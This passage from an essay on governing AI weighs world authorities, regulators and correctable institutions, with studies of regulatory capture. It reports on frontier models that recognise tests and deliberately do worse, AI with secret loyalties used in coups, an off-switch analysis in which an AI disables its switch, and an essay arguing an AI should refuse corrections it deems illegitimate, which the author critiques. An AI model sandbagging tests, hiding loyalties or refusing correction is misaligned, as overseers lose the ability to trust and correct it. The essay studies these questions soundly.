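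A government that depends less on its citizens does not necessarily stop being democratic. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although oil money reduces a government's need for taxpayers. But it already had strong democratic institutions, and its government still needed Norwegians to run everything else. The pace of the change is also disputed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, points out that people who expected disempowerment five or ten years ago would have predicted much more unemployment by now. He admits that this could change if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

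Gradual disempowerment is a strange argument against an AI authority, because it could happen without one. If competition forces companies and countries to replace people with AI, a common rule could let them all stop. This fits Raz's view that authority can help people coordinate. An authority would make matters worse if it replaced its own inspectors with AI systems that nobody could understand, or came to depend on the AI companies for its budget.

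### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that, according to sources, a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. People who hold this view argue that once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over authority. They compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

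Mills connected the view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems would hand out resources according to what they thought made sense to reward. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

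Amodei responded on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He favoured letting AI complete such tasks in many cases, but would slow or stop some uses, especially if AI was developing the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

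Other executives had already spoken out against a handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a handover a terrible idea and said people must stay in control as systems become more capable. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Mills's follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

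Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for any company to build machines that could replace people, so a promise of democratic control comes late.

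People can believe a handover will happen without wanting it. In an essay, Ball calls this belief the "silent consensus". He thinks people share it because a handover seems inevitable to them, and says he despises the consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. It was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everybody dying.

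The executives all say they reject rule by AI, and they all sell systems that do more and more work without people. The argument for a handover is Raz's older case for authority, applied to machines that judge better than people do, so Raz's limits apply to it as well. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up very few decisions worth making personally, and can take a different car tomorrow. But people may have good reason to decide for themselves how their society shares out its wealth, even if they decide badly, and a system that controlled everyone's income would be difficult to remove.

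Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, but a task can turn into governing. Suppose a regulator uses an AI system to test new models. The system is completing a task as long as officials can check its reasoning and overrule it. If they approve whatever it recommends because they can no longer follow its reasoning, the system is governing, even though nobody decided that it should. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears this loss of understanding more than killer robots. He worries that in five, ten or twenty years, people may have no idea what is happening.

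### Which authorities the argument counts against

The fear of permanent rule is a much stronger argument against a world authority that ran the most advanced AI itself, as Baruch's authority would have run the atomic plants, than against a national regulator that tests models and can block their release. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has uncontested military and economic dominance, as many loyal AI systems as it wants, and a determination to stay in power. The national regulator has none of these. It could be captured or become rigid, but a legislature backed by an army could still close it.

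The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is harder to judge. Under a ban on superintelligence, the council in charge wouldn't have it either. But Finnveden and colleagues think roughly human-level AI would be enough for lock-in, and the council would supervise most of the world's advanced chips. If the United States and China agreed to use those chips together, the countries without a vote could do little to stop them. Scher and colleagues rely on the two governments' distrust of each other to prevent such an agreement.

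The two fears also rest on different assumptions about AI. People who want a strong authority mostly think nobody knows how to make powerful AI do what its makers intend, whereas a permanent tyranny would need AI that reliably does what the tyrant intends. These assumptions can't both be true at once, but the second could become true later. An authority created while AI was uncontrollable might still exist when engineers learned to control it, and its leaders would then be well placed to use the engineers' methods. Forethought adds that a would-be ruler might not wait for reliable control, and could stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal.

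The danger would remain without an authority. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Daly, 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*). Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the most likely leaders of a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Rivals and the state's courts and police can restrain a company, but only while no company is far ahead and the state has inspectors who can tell what the companies are doing.

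Forethought therefore wants governments to supervise AI companies more closely, but to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce some other risk. It thinks coups would be significantly more likely if only one project were at the frontier. Supporters of a strong authority would say there is such a risk, because competing projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one careful project. The two views conflict mainly over who should build powerful AI. An authority that only inspects other people's projects can allow several of them to exist.

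*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representative of humanity's diversity, rather than companies or governments, set the pace of AI development. The assembly would have no soldiers or chips of its own, so a tyrant would find it hard to use as a base for seizing power. But it would also have to rely on governments to enforce its decisions, and a government could ignore any decision it disliked.

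### Safeguards against the coordinator

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is one of the few proposals for AI oversight that treat the overseer as a possible threat. Its plan borrows from bank regulation. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to groups of independent experts. The coordinator would also estimate how much harm each internal model could do by multiplying its training compute by a score between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and another for how many systems and users it reaches. Models with high estimates would need more testing and tighter controls.

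Such a coordinator would know where the most powerful AI systems were and how well their owners protected them. Mehta warns that it could use safety reports to spy on companies, force them to help intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models, or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. A hostile government could also inherit a voluntary reporting system and make it compulsory without changing its structure. As evidence that governments' aims can shift, Mehta notes that the US government recently revoked an order on AI safety and turned its AI safety institute towards standards and innovation.

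Mehta proposes several safeguards:

- The law would limit what the coordinator may use the reports for, with penalties for any other use.
- The coordinator would not collect the models themselves, data about users or commercial secrets.
- A board with members from AI companies and civil society would oversee the coordinator and publish reports on what data it had looked at.
- Companies could challenge important decisions in court.
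- The system would have a sunset clause.

Most of these safeguards work only if someone outside the coordinator stays independent. Penalties need a prosecutor who will bring charges, and a court challenge needs a judge whose rulings the government obeys. If a ruler already controlled the courts and the legislature, the judges would approve the abuses and the legislators would renew the law. The limit on collecting data is less dependent on outsiders because nobody can misuse information the coordinator never had, though a hostile government could start demanding it. The sunset clause also helps while the legislature is still divided, since the ruler's opponents would only have to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal. Mehta says the safeguards reduce the danger without removing it, and that any plan with a central coordinator has the same weakness.

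Forethought focuses on preventing one person from gaining enough force to ignore courts and legislatures. It recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that nobody personally direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. It also recommends that independent teams search models for secret loyalties and that the legislature have its own technical experts, so it doesn't have to rely on the government's claims. The searches may be difficult because frontier models, according to evidence Mehta cites, can recognise tests and deliberately do worse on them. A system with a secret loyalty would have good reason to mislead testers in the same way.

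A powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought thinks some would survive because no one person could remove them, and that leaders may agree to them now because they do not yet know who would win a struggle for control. Leaders have less reason to agree as one company or government pulls ahead, so the protections have to be in place before AI can give much help with a coup. But governments may not prepare in such an orderly way. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects them to make much of their AI policy while responding to one urgent problem after another, and emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

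## The case for authorities that stay easy to correct

Emergency powers do the most harm when nobody can take them back. The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theorists since Plato had neglected this problem because they kept asking who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he asked instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

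Popper returned to the subject in *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel. He wrote that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those in which they can't. A government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, whoever is in it. The argument doesn't assume that voters are wise, so it holds even if Bagg is right to doubt how much they know. It requires only that voters notice when things are going badly and can act on it.

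But when voters remove ministers, a regulator's officials keep their jobs, and Popper admitted that people can hold officials to account only with difficulty, if at all. Keeping an AI authority correctable therefore requires tools besides elections.

### Small steps and review dates

Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, aim at a definite problem, watch the results and adjust. He called this piecemeal social engineering and compared it to the way engineers improve a machine. A sweeping reform changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Its planners also need a lot of power, and they tend to silence the critics who would tell them what is going wrong.

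A legislature that took this advice might first let an AI regulator delay a model's release for 90 days. The regulator would publish a forecast of how many dangerous models the delay would catch, and legislators would compare it with the results before granting a power to refuse release. If they instead introduced licences, new liability rules and a computing limit in the same month, and accidents then halved, they would not know which of the three to keep. A delay is also easy to reverse. A developer whose harmless model was delayed loses 90 days but can still release it, which would be impossible if the regulator had ordered every copy deleted.

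Fixed terms make the comparison happen regularly. Suppose the regulator's powers expire after five years and independent reviewers report six months before then. As with Mehta's sunset clause, the regulator's defenders would have to win a vote to keep it, although legislators could still renew the law without reading the review.

### Several authorities instead of one

Even a regulator subject to good review can try only one set of rules at a time. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom thought several authorities could learn faster than one. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers at the time thought this was chaos and wanted to merge the local governments.

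In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' view by comparing police departments in several American cities. They found no case in which a large central department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But the best size depended on the service, since metropolitan areas did better when only a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories.

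Maine's lobster fishery combines local and central rules. Groups of fishermen from each harbour decided who could fish in their waters and punished outsiders by secretly destroying their gear. The state protected egg-bearing lobsters and set size limits. When stocks fell in the 1920s and many local groups could not enforce the rules, the state stepped in and threatened to close the fishery. Stocks had recovered by the late 1930s. By the late 1990s the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobstermen.

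Elinor Ostrom argued for local experiments partly because there are too many possible sets of rules for any planner to analyse. If a fishery's rules have seven parts and each part has five possible versions, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Communities that each try a few combinations can copy what works elsewhere, and one community's mistake does not ruin the rest. She also warned that local bosses may take over, that some groups never organise, and that a small group cannot manage a resource that outsiders also use.

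That last danger is serious for AI. Suppose five countries each have a regulator that misses a dangerous model one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block the model everywhere, the chance that it gets through is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If any one of them can approve its release worldwide, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Adding regulators therefore reduces the risk when each has a veto, but increases it when each can approve a release for everyone. Regulators can safely experiment with different rules for a biased hiring system, because it does its damage where an employer uses it. Experimenting is less safe with a model that anyone can download and use to make a weapon, because one country's mistaken approval can endanger all the others.

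Overlapping authorities also make it harder to know whom to blame. Popper preferred two-party systems to coalitions because voters can punish a single governing party and the losers have to learn from defeat. If a state regulator, a federal one and a private auditor all approved a model that later caused a disaster, each could blame the other two.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI in which some advanced AI systems count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that these systems now make decisions and shape information on a scale that used to require organisations, but does not claim that they are persons. The proposal uses checks and balances to stop any of the four from becoming too powerful. This is a sensible way to look for concentrations of power, but letting AI systems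 do much of the checking would be risky, because people might then be unable to correct them.

### Which rules to make easy to change

A legislature can also make some rules much easier to change than others. In *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude, Hanazawa argues that societies never agreed on correct values, so they have lasted by keeping their answers open to change. Hanazawa draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished rules about conduct from rules about how to make and change rules.

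An AI regulator's list of forbidden capabilities is a rule about conduct, and officials should be able to revise it within weeks as models improve. The procedure for dismissing the regulator's head is a rule about who decides. Legislators might require two votes to change it, with an election in between, so that a government could not rewrite it just to overturn one decision. Levinson observes that structures last better than policies, which suggests that this division could also be stable. Hanazawa would give the strongest protection to a single rule, that nobody may eliminate correctability, though even this rule would be very hard to change rather than impossible.

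Somebody would have to interpret that rule, and a government that bans an opposition party may say the party was the real threat to correctability. Officials can also disguise a basic change as a change to a detail, as Roosevelt tried to do with the number of Supreme Court justices.

Hanazawa points to the abolition of slavery as a case of institutions changing from within or under pressure. Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of its empire by statute in 1833. The United States had a procedure for amending its constitution, but the slaveholding states had enough votes to block an amendment and enslaved people had no vote, so abolition took a civil war. The American case fails Popper's test, and it shows that a correction procedure can be worth little to the people who most need it if they are not allowed to start it.

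### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes making regulators replaceable. Under their proposal, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods of meeting the government's goals. If a regulator fails, the government can withdraw its licence and move its clients to another without abolishing or rebuilding the whole system.

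Private regulators could help where companies know more than officials do, since they could pay engineers well and profit from inventing better tests. But a developer that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many top-rated bonds turned out to be nearly worthless. The scheme therefore depends on a government that can judge results and is willing to punish bad ones, so the government needs protection from capture too.

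A government can easily judge private regulators by their results when accidents are common, but results are weak evidence when disasters are rare. Suppose the clients of a good private regulator have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a bad one have a one in 100 chance. The chance of a decade without disaster is 99 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. After ten years the government would probably see two perfect records, and the bad regulator might well have more clients because it was cheaper. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for fraud or medical errors than for catastrophes, where the government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods instead of waiting for results.

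### Resilience instead of central control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for applying this outlook to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that its effects on society would unfold over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products, and other organisations have to change how they work, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, people will have time to notice problems and respond.

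Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can fully predict. Software makers should use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals use AI to find them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders in case someone has used AI to design a pathogen. Such defences still work if a dangerous model leaks. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that concentrates power and leaves everybody exposed if the few make a mistake. They would rather have several regulators than one, and want better accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research into risks.

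They acknowledged that some of these measures, such as encouraging competition and releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one were possible. Their case therefore depends heavily on the forecast. Ball noted that unemployment was lower than expected, which fits slow adoption in the wider economy. But AI companies adopted their own products within a few years, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If the danger comes from what happens inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives the public little extra time. Early warnings and whistleblower protection are worth having on either forecast, but the case for open release depends on the slow forecast being right.

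### When it pays to accept correction

All these tools rely on the assumption that people's corrections will usually improve matters. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when that assumption gives a machine a reason to accept correction. In their model, a robot wants only what is good for its owner but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the plan and wait for the owner to allow it or press the switch.

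In an invented example, the robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 60 − 40 = 20 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner judges the plan correctly with probability *p*, waiting is worth 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 40 on average.

| Chance that the owner judges correctly | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
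|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | Wait |
| 70% | 30 | Wait |
| 50% | 10 | Act at once (20) |
| 10% | −30 | Act at once (20) |

If a robot is 60 per cent sure of its plan, waiting for its owner's decision is worthwhile only if the owner is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the robot is 90 per cent sure, the owner has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

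If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, their general formula gives the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice as *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*, where *μ* is the value the robot expects and *σ*² measures its uncertainty. The owner's responsiveness, *r*, is how much her chance of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random.

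An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making robots as unsure as possible would make them less useful. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies gets little done because it keeps asking about things it ought to know. This loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more options to choose from.

The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose the plan has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Acting at once now has an expected value of −10, so the robot's best alternative to waiting for the owner's decision is to switch itself off. Waiting is better than switching off if the owner is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. When a mistake would do great harm, even a corrector who is right only slightly more than half the time can be useful, which helps the case for letting outsiders overrule AI developers.

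Later work found more ways for the argument to fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the human and the AI have seen different evidence, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Similarly, a minister who has not seen a secret test result might sensibly approve a model that the regulator knows is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is imperfect, an AI system that is certain about what the human wants will disable its switch, so uncertainty is necessary, though not sufficient.

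### A regulator under a hostile government

The owner in the last row of the table is worse than random, usually stopping good plans and allowing bad ones, which makes waiting worse than doing nothing. A regulator could face a corrector like this if an election brought in a government that wanted to use the regulator against its opponents.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models how such a government could exploit the AI systems it inherits for making administrative decisions. These decisions need clear standards and records so that people can check them. In a traditional regulator, a leader who wanted to harass opponents would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some would refuse or talk to the press. If an AI system does the reviewing, the leader's staff can keep rewording a decision until it passes. Insiders can also learn what they can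 get away with from the same standards that let outsiders catch violations.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of both passing review and doing lasting damage. Twenty attempts in one office give the government an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. If ten offices use the same system and allow 20 attempts each, the chance is 87 per cent.

Clear standards also prevent open abuse, so Peterson's model does not favour vagueness. Under loose standards, a hostile government might have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by open abuse and a 10 per cent chance by quiet abuse, or 55 per cent overall. Moderate standards might change these to 20 and 20 per cent, lowering the overall chance to 36 per cent. Very rigid standards might leave open abuse at 15 per cent but raise quiet abuse to 40, bringing the overall chance back up to 49 per cent. Standardising decisions protects people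 up to a point, after which it helps whoever wants to misuse the system.

Peterson considers three safeguards. Legislators can limit how many versions of a decision political leaders may submit. They can separate the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, which makes the feedback less useful for planning abuse. They can also let victims challenge decisions quickly. In the example, cutting the attempts from 20 to five per office lowers the figure from 87 per cent to 39, and courts fast enough to reverse half of the successes lower it further, to 22. Better records for outside overseers also help, provided they do not make the system more predictable to insiders. These safeguards have to exist before the hostile government takes power. Peterson also finds that a government that expands such a system under temporary pressure may leave behind procedures that later democratic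 governments only partly undo.

Officials cannot simply copy the robot's reasoning, though. The robot has no interests apart from its owner's, whereas officials who decide that a new government is unfit to correct them may be protecting their jobs. The game also takes the robot's ownership as settled, but officials may dispute the authority of a hostile government that won a fair election. Its voters are entitled to change the regulator's course even if the regulator's judgement is better, as Hershovitz's objection to Raz implies. Finally, the game is played only once, whereas in a democracy accepting a bad correction today can help preserve voters' power to remove the government later. That is no reason to accept a correction that would stop the next election from being free.

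Unlike the robot, a regulator also consists of many people, so individual officials can refuse an unlawful order, resign or ask a court to decide without the regulator as a whole declaring itself independent.

### Comparing institutions with AI systems

Participants in a 2025 exchange on an AI safety forum discussed whether institutions are easier to correct than AI systems. One said that people are far from perfect at keeping institutions correctable. Another replied that the useful comparison was between an institution such as the US Federal Reserve and an imagined AI system with the same abilities and powers. Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and it broadly pursues them within the law. The second participant thought that if an AI system with that much power behaved as well, people would say somebody had solved the problem of controlling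 AI.

The same participant thought institutions might still be harder to correct than AI systems. Nobody can copy a central bank to test it, or adjust it in tiny steps as engineers adjust a model during training. Powerful institutions also already exist and can defend themselves, while engineers can still design future powerful AI systems. The first participant agreed that it was hard to choose a fair standard for the comparison.

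The Federal Reserve is an odd example of correctability, because Congress protected it from elected politicians. Its record shows that an institution can stick to the goal it was given, which is different from accepting a new one. Congress can change that goal by passing an ordinary law, but seldom does. The Fed is safer than the imagined AI system largely because it runs on people, who work slowly, share the habits of the society around them and sometimes refuse orders. A regulator that replaces its staff with AI systems loses much of that advantage.

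### Who judges the correction

If obeying everybody is dangerous, an AI system could perhaps obey only legitimate corrections. A 2026 essay that its author wrote with Claude calls this conditional corrigibility. The essay argues that an AI system that always obeys would be the perfect tool for a dictator, and might also learn to manipulate its overseers into giving orders that serve its existing goals. It concludes that an AI system should accept a correction if and only if its original designers would have intended it if they were well enough informed.

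In this proposal, the system that people are trying to correct also judges whether the condition holds. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 corrections are legitimate and ten are abuses, and that the system classifies each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will refuse nine or ten abuses but also about 50 legitimate corrections, so about five out of six refusals will be mistakes. Stopping the abuses might justify these mistakes if the abuses were terrible enough. But the calculation applies only if the system is sound. A system with faulty values may also be wrong about what its designers would have wanted, and it would then refuse the corrections it most needs.

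The essay accepts that a system able to judge such cases well would be good enough to govern, and treats this as a reason to let it govern. People who want to keep authorities correctable would conclude that it should not govern, because they could no longer remove a system that governed on these terms. A regulator would be just as hard to remove if it obeyed the legislature only when it thought the founders would have approved.

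Constitutional governments handle the same difficulty by having a third party judge the dispute. If a minister orders a regulator to drop an investigation, a court decides whether the order is lawful. The court can also be wrong or captured, so it too must be guarded, as part of Hurwicz's circle of guards. Hanazawa wants AI systems to act as witnesses in such disputes, giving evidence but not deciding. This would help only if the judges could check the evidence. AI can now select the information, raise the objections, advise the judge and draft the new rule, and Hanazawa warns that people might believe they were still correcting a system after losing the ability to do so.

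### Promises from a body that can change

A different objection starts from time inconsistency. If legislators can always change an authority's rules, people have little reason to rely on those rules.

Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $10 billion to build and would earn it $3 billion a year for as long as a rule keeps models without them off the market. If the developer thinks a minister has an even chance of scrapping the rule at the end of each year, it expects the rule to last two years and the safeguards to earn $6 billion, so it doesn't build them. If the law guarantees the rule for five years, the safeguards will earn $15 billion, so the developer builds them.

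A rule can therefore be easy to correct without being open to change on any given day. But under a fixed term, a developer that finishes its plans in the fourth year can count on only one more year of the rule. Legislators could instead vote on changes at any time but have each one take effect four years later, a longer version of the delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested. Every developer could then count on at least four years and $12 billion. However, a useless or harmful rule would also last four more years after everyone had recognised it as a mistake, which is a long time in AI.

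Longer promises are harder to combine with regular review. If the United States and China agreed to halt the most dangerous research but reviewed the agreement every five years, each would have to keep its engineers and chips ready in case the other resumed. That would make resuming easier and the other side more nervous. Supporters of correctable authorities can answer that only the limits on research need to come up for review. Inspections would continue throughout, so neither government could use a review to restart in secret.

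## How often regulators are captured, and which safeguards work

Stigler thought that industries generally get the regulation they want, while Carpenter and Moss suspected that capture seldom does enough damage to leave the public worse off than it would be with no regulator. Nobody has settled the question by counting cases. That would require sampling regulators at random, working out what each should have done for the public, and proving that an industry caused it to act differently.

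Economists have looked for situations in which supervisors are assigned to firms at random, or nearly so. If a bank gets a worse rating whenever one particular supervisor examines it, the difference probably lies with the supervisor. Such studies are good at detecting leniency but less good at explaining it. An official may be lenient with a bank because of a promised job or out of pity for a struggling town, and only the first looks much like capture.

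### Auditors paid by the plants they check

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send the readings to the state regulator. Plants paid a suspiciously low price of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a full audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000 rupees.

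*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to test what would happen if auditors stopped depending on the plants they audited. The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new four-part system, and the rest kept the old one.

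- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

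Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Independent engineers who took the same measurement at the same plants found that 41 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent under the new system.

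Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The same firms were more honest where a favourable report didn't win them business, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution clearly fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most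 of the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limits afterwards.

Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have done much less under a regulator that never punished anyone. The independent audits in Burnat and Davidson's model of AI vendors also rely on penalties.

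The auditors were private contractors, so their false reports were not, strictly speaking, regulatory capture. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry had even asked a court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. Everyone involved thought the system was producing bad information, yet plants kept buying audits and the regulator kept collecting them, which is roughly what Merton's theory of goal displacement predicts.

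### Two supervisors for the same bank

State-chartered American banks offer a way to test regulators, because a 1994 law led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many of them. Examinations happen every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size, and supervisors alternate to spare banks two examinations in one year. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 (most troubled). A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance costs and block its plans to merge or open branches.

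*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The supervisors took turns on a set timetable, so neither should have found the banks in systematically worse condition. If both had applied the same standard, each would have issued about half of the downgrades. Federal supervisors issued 62 per cent of them, and 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors issued 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was largest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

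This is strong evidence that two regulators can apply the same rules differently, but it doesn't by itself show which of them was right. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at where state supervisors were most lenient. The gap was about 50 per cent wider where local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners or had more experienced ones. Several measures of corruption in a state's government did not predict leniency.

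State supervisors also depend on fees from the banks, and larger banks pay more. Supervisors were more lenient towards larger banks, as capture theory would predict. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so worry about jobs or a lack of skill could have produced the same result. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that concern for the local economy and lack of resources explain most of the leniency. Their measures cannot easily rule out Kwak's cultural capture, because an official can sincerely equate the health of local banks with the good of the state without being corrupt. But Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the banks deliberately encouraged this attitude, and the study has none.

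Leniency towards a weak bank can be expensive for the public. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and the government had to accept bigger discounts when it sold the failed banks' assets. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures, because a declining local economy could both make supervisors lenient and ruin the banks.

In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner used the same rotation to get stronger evidence of cause and effect. When the 2008 financial crisis began, the timetable happened to send federal examiners to some banks and the more lenient state examiners to others. The two groups of banks had looked alike beforehand. Among 3,610 banks, strict supervision early in the crisis raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, a large increase given the average failure rate of 3.4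 per cent. In most of these cases, a supervisor had decided to close the bank.

Strict supervision also made closures faster and cheaper. Among 116 failed banks, supervisors closed the strictly supervised ones about 430 days sooner. The average failure cost the federal insurance fund 22 per cent of the bank's assets, and strict supervision lowered that cost by about 9 percentage points. For a bank with $1 billion in assets, this would save the fund about $92 million of an average cost of $220 million.

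The saving is less certain than the effect on closures, because the estimate comes from only 116 banks. Strict supervisors may also have closed some healthier banks, whose failures cost less, so a lower average cost does not show that the insurance fund paid less in total. For example, the fund pays $75 million whether a lenient supervisor closes three banks at $25 million each or a strict one closes five at $15 million each.

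Strict supervision also hurt borrowers. From 2008 to 2013, lending by strictly supervised banks grew by about 6 percentage points less than it otherwise would have, and these banks ended up with fewer branches and employees. Some of the missing loans may have been new money for customers who could not repay old debts, and those loans were not worth making. But loans to ordinary businesses fell too. Correia and colleagues present this as a trade-off and leave open whether strictness made the public better off overall. A state supervisor who was lenient with banks to protect local jobs may have been serving some of the public while harming the rest.

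### Officials who later work for the industry

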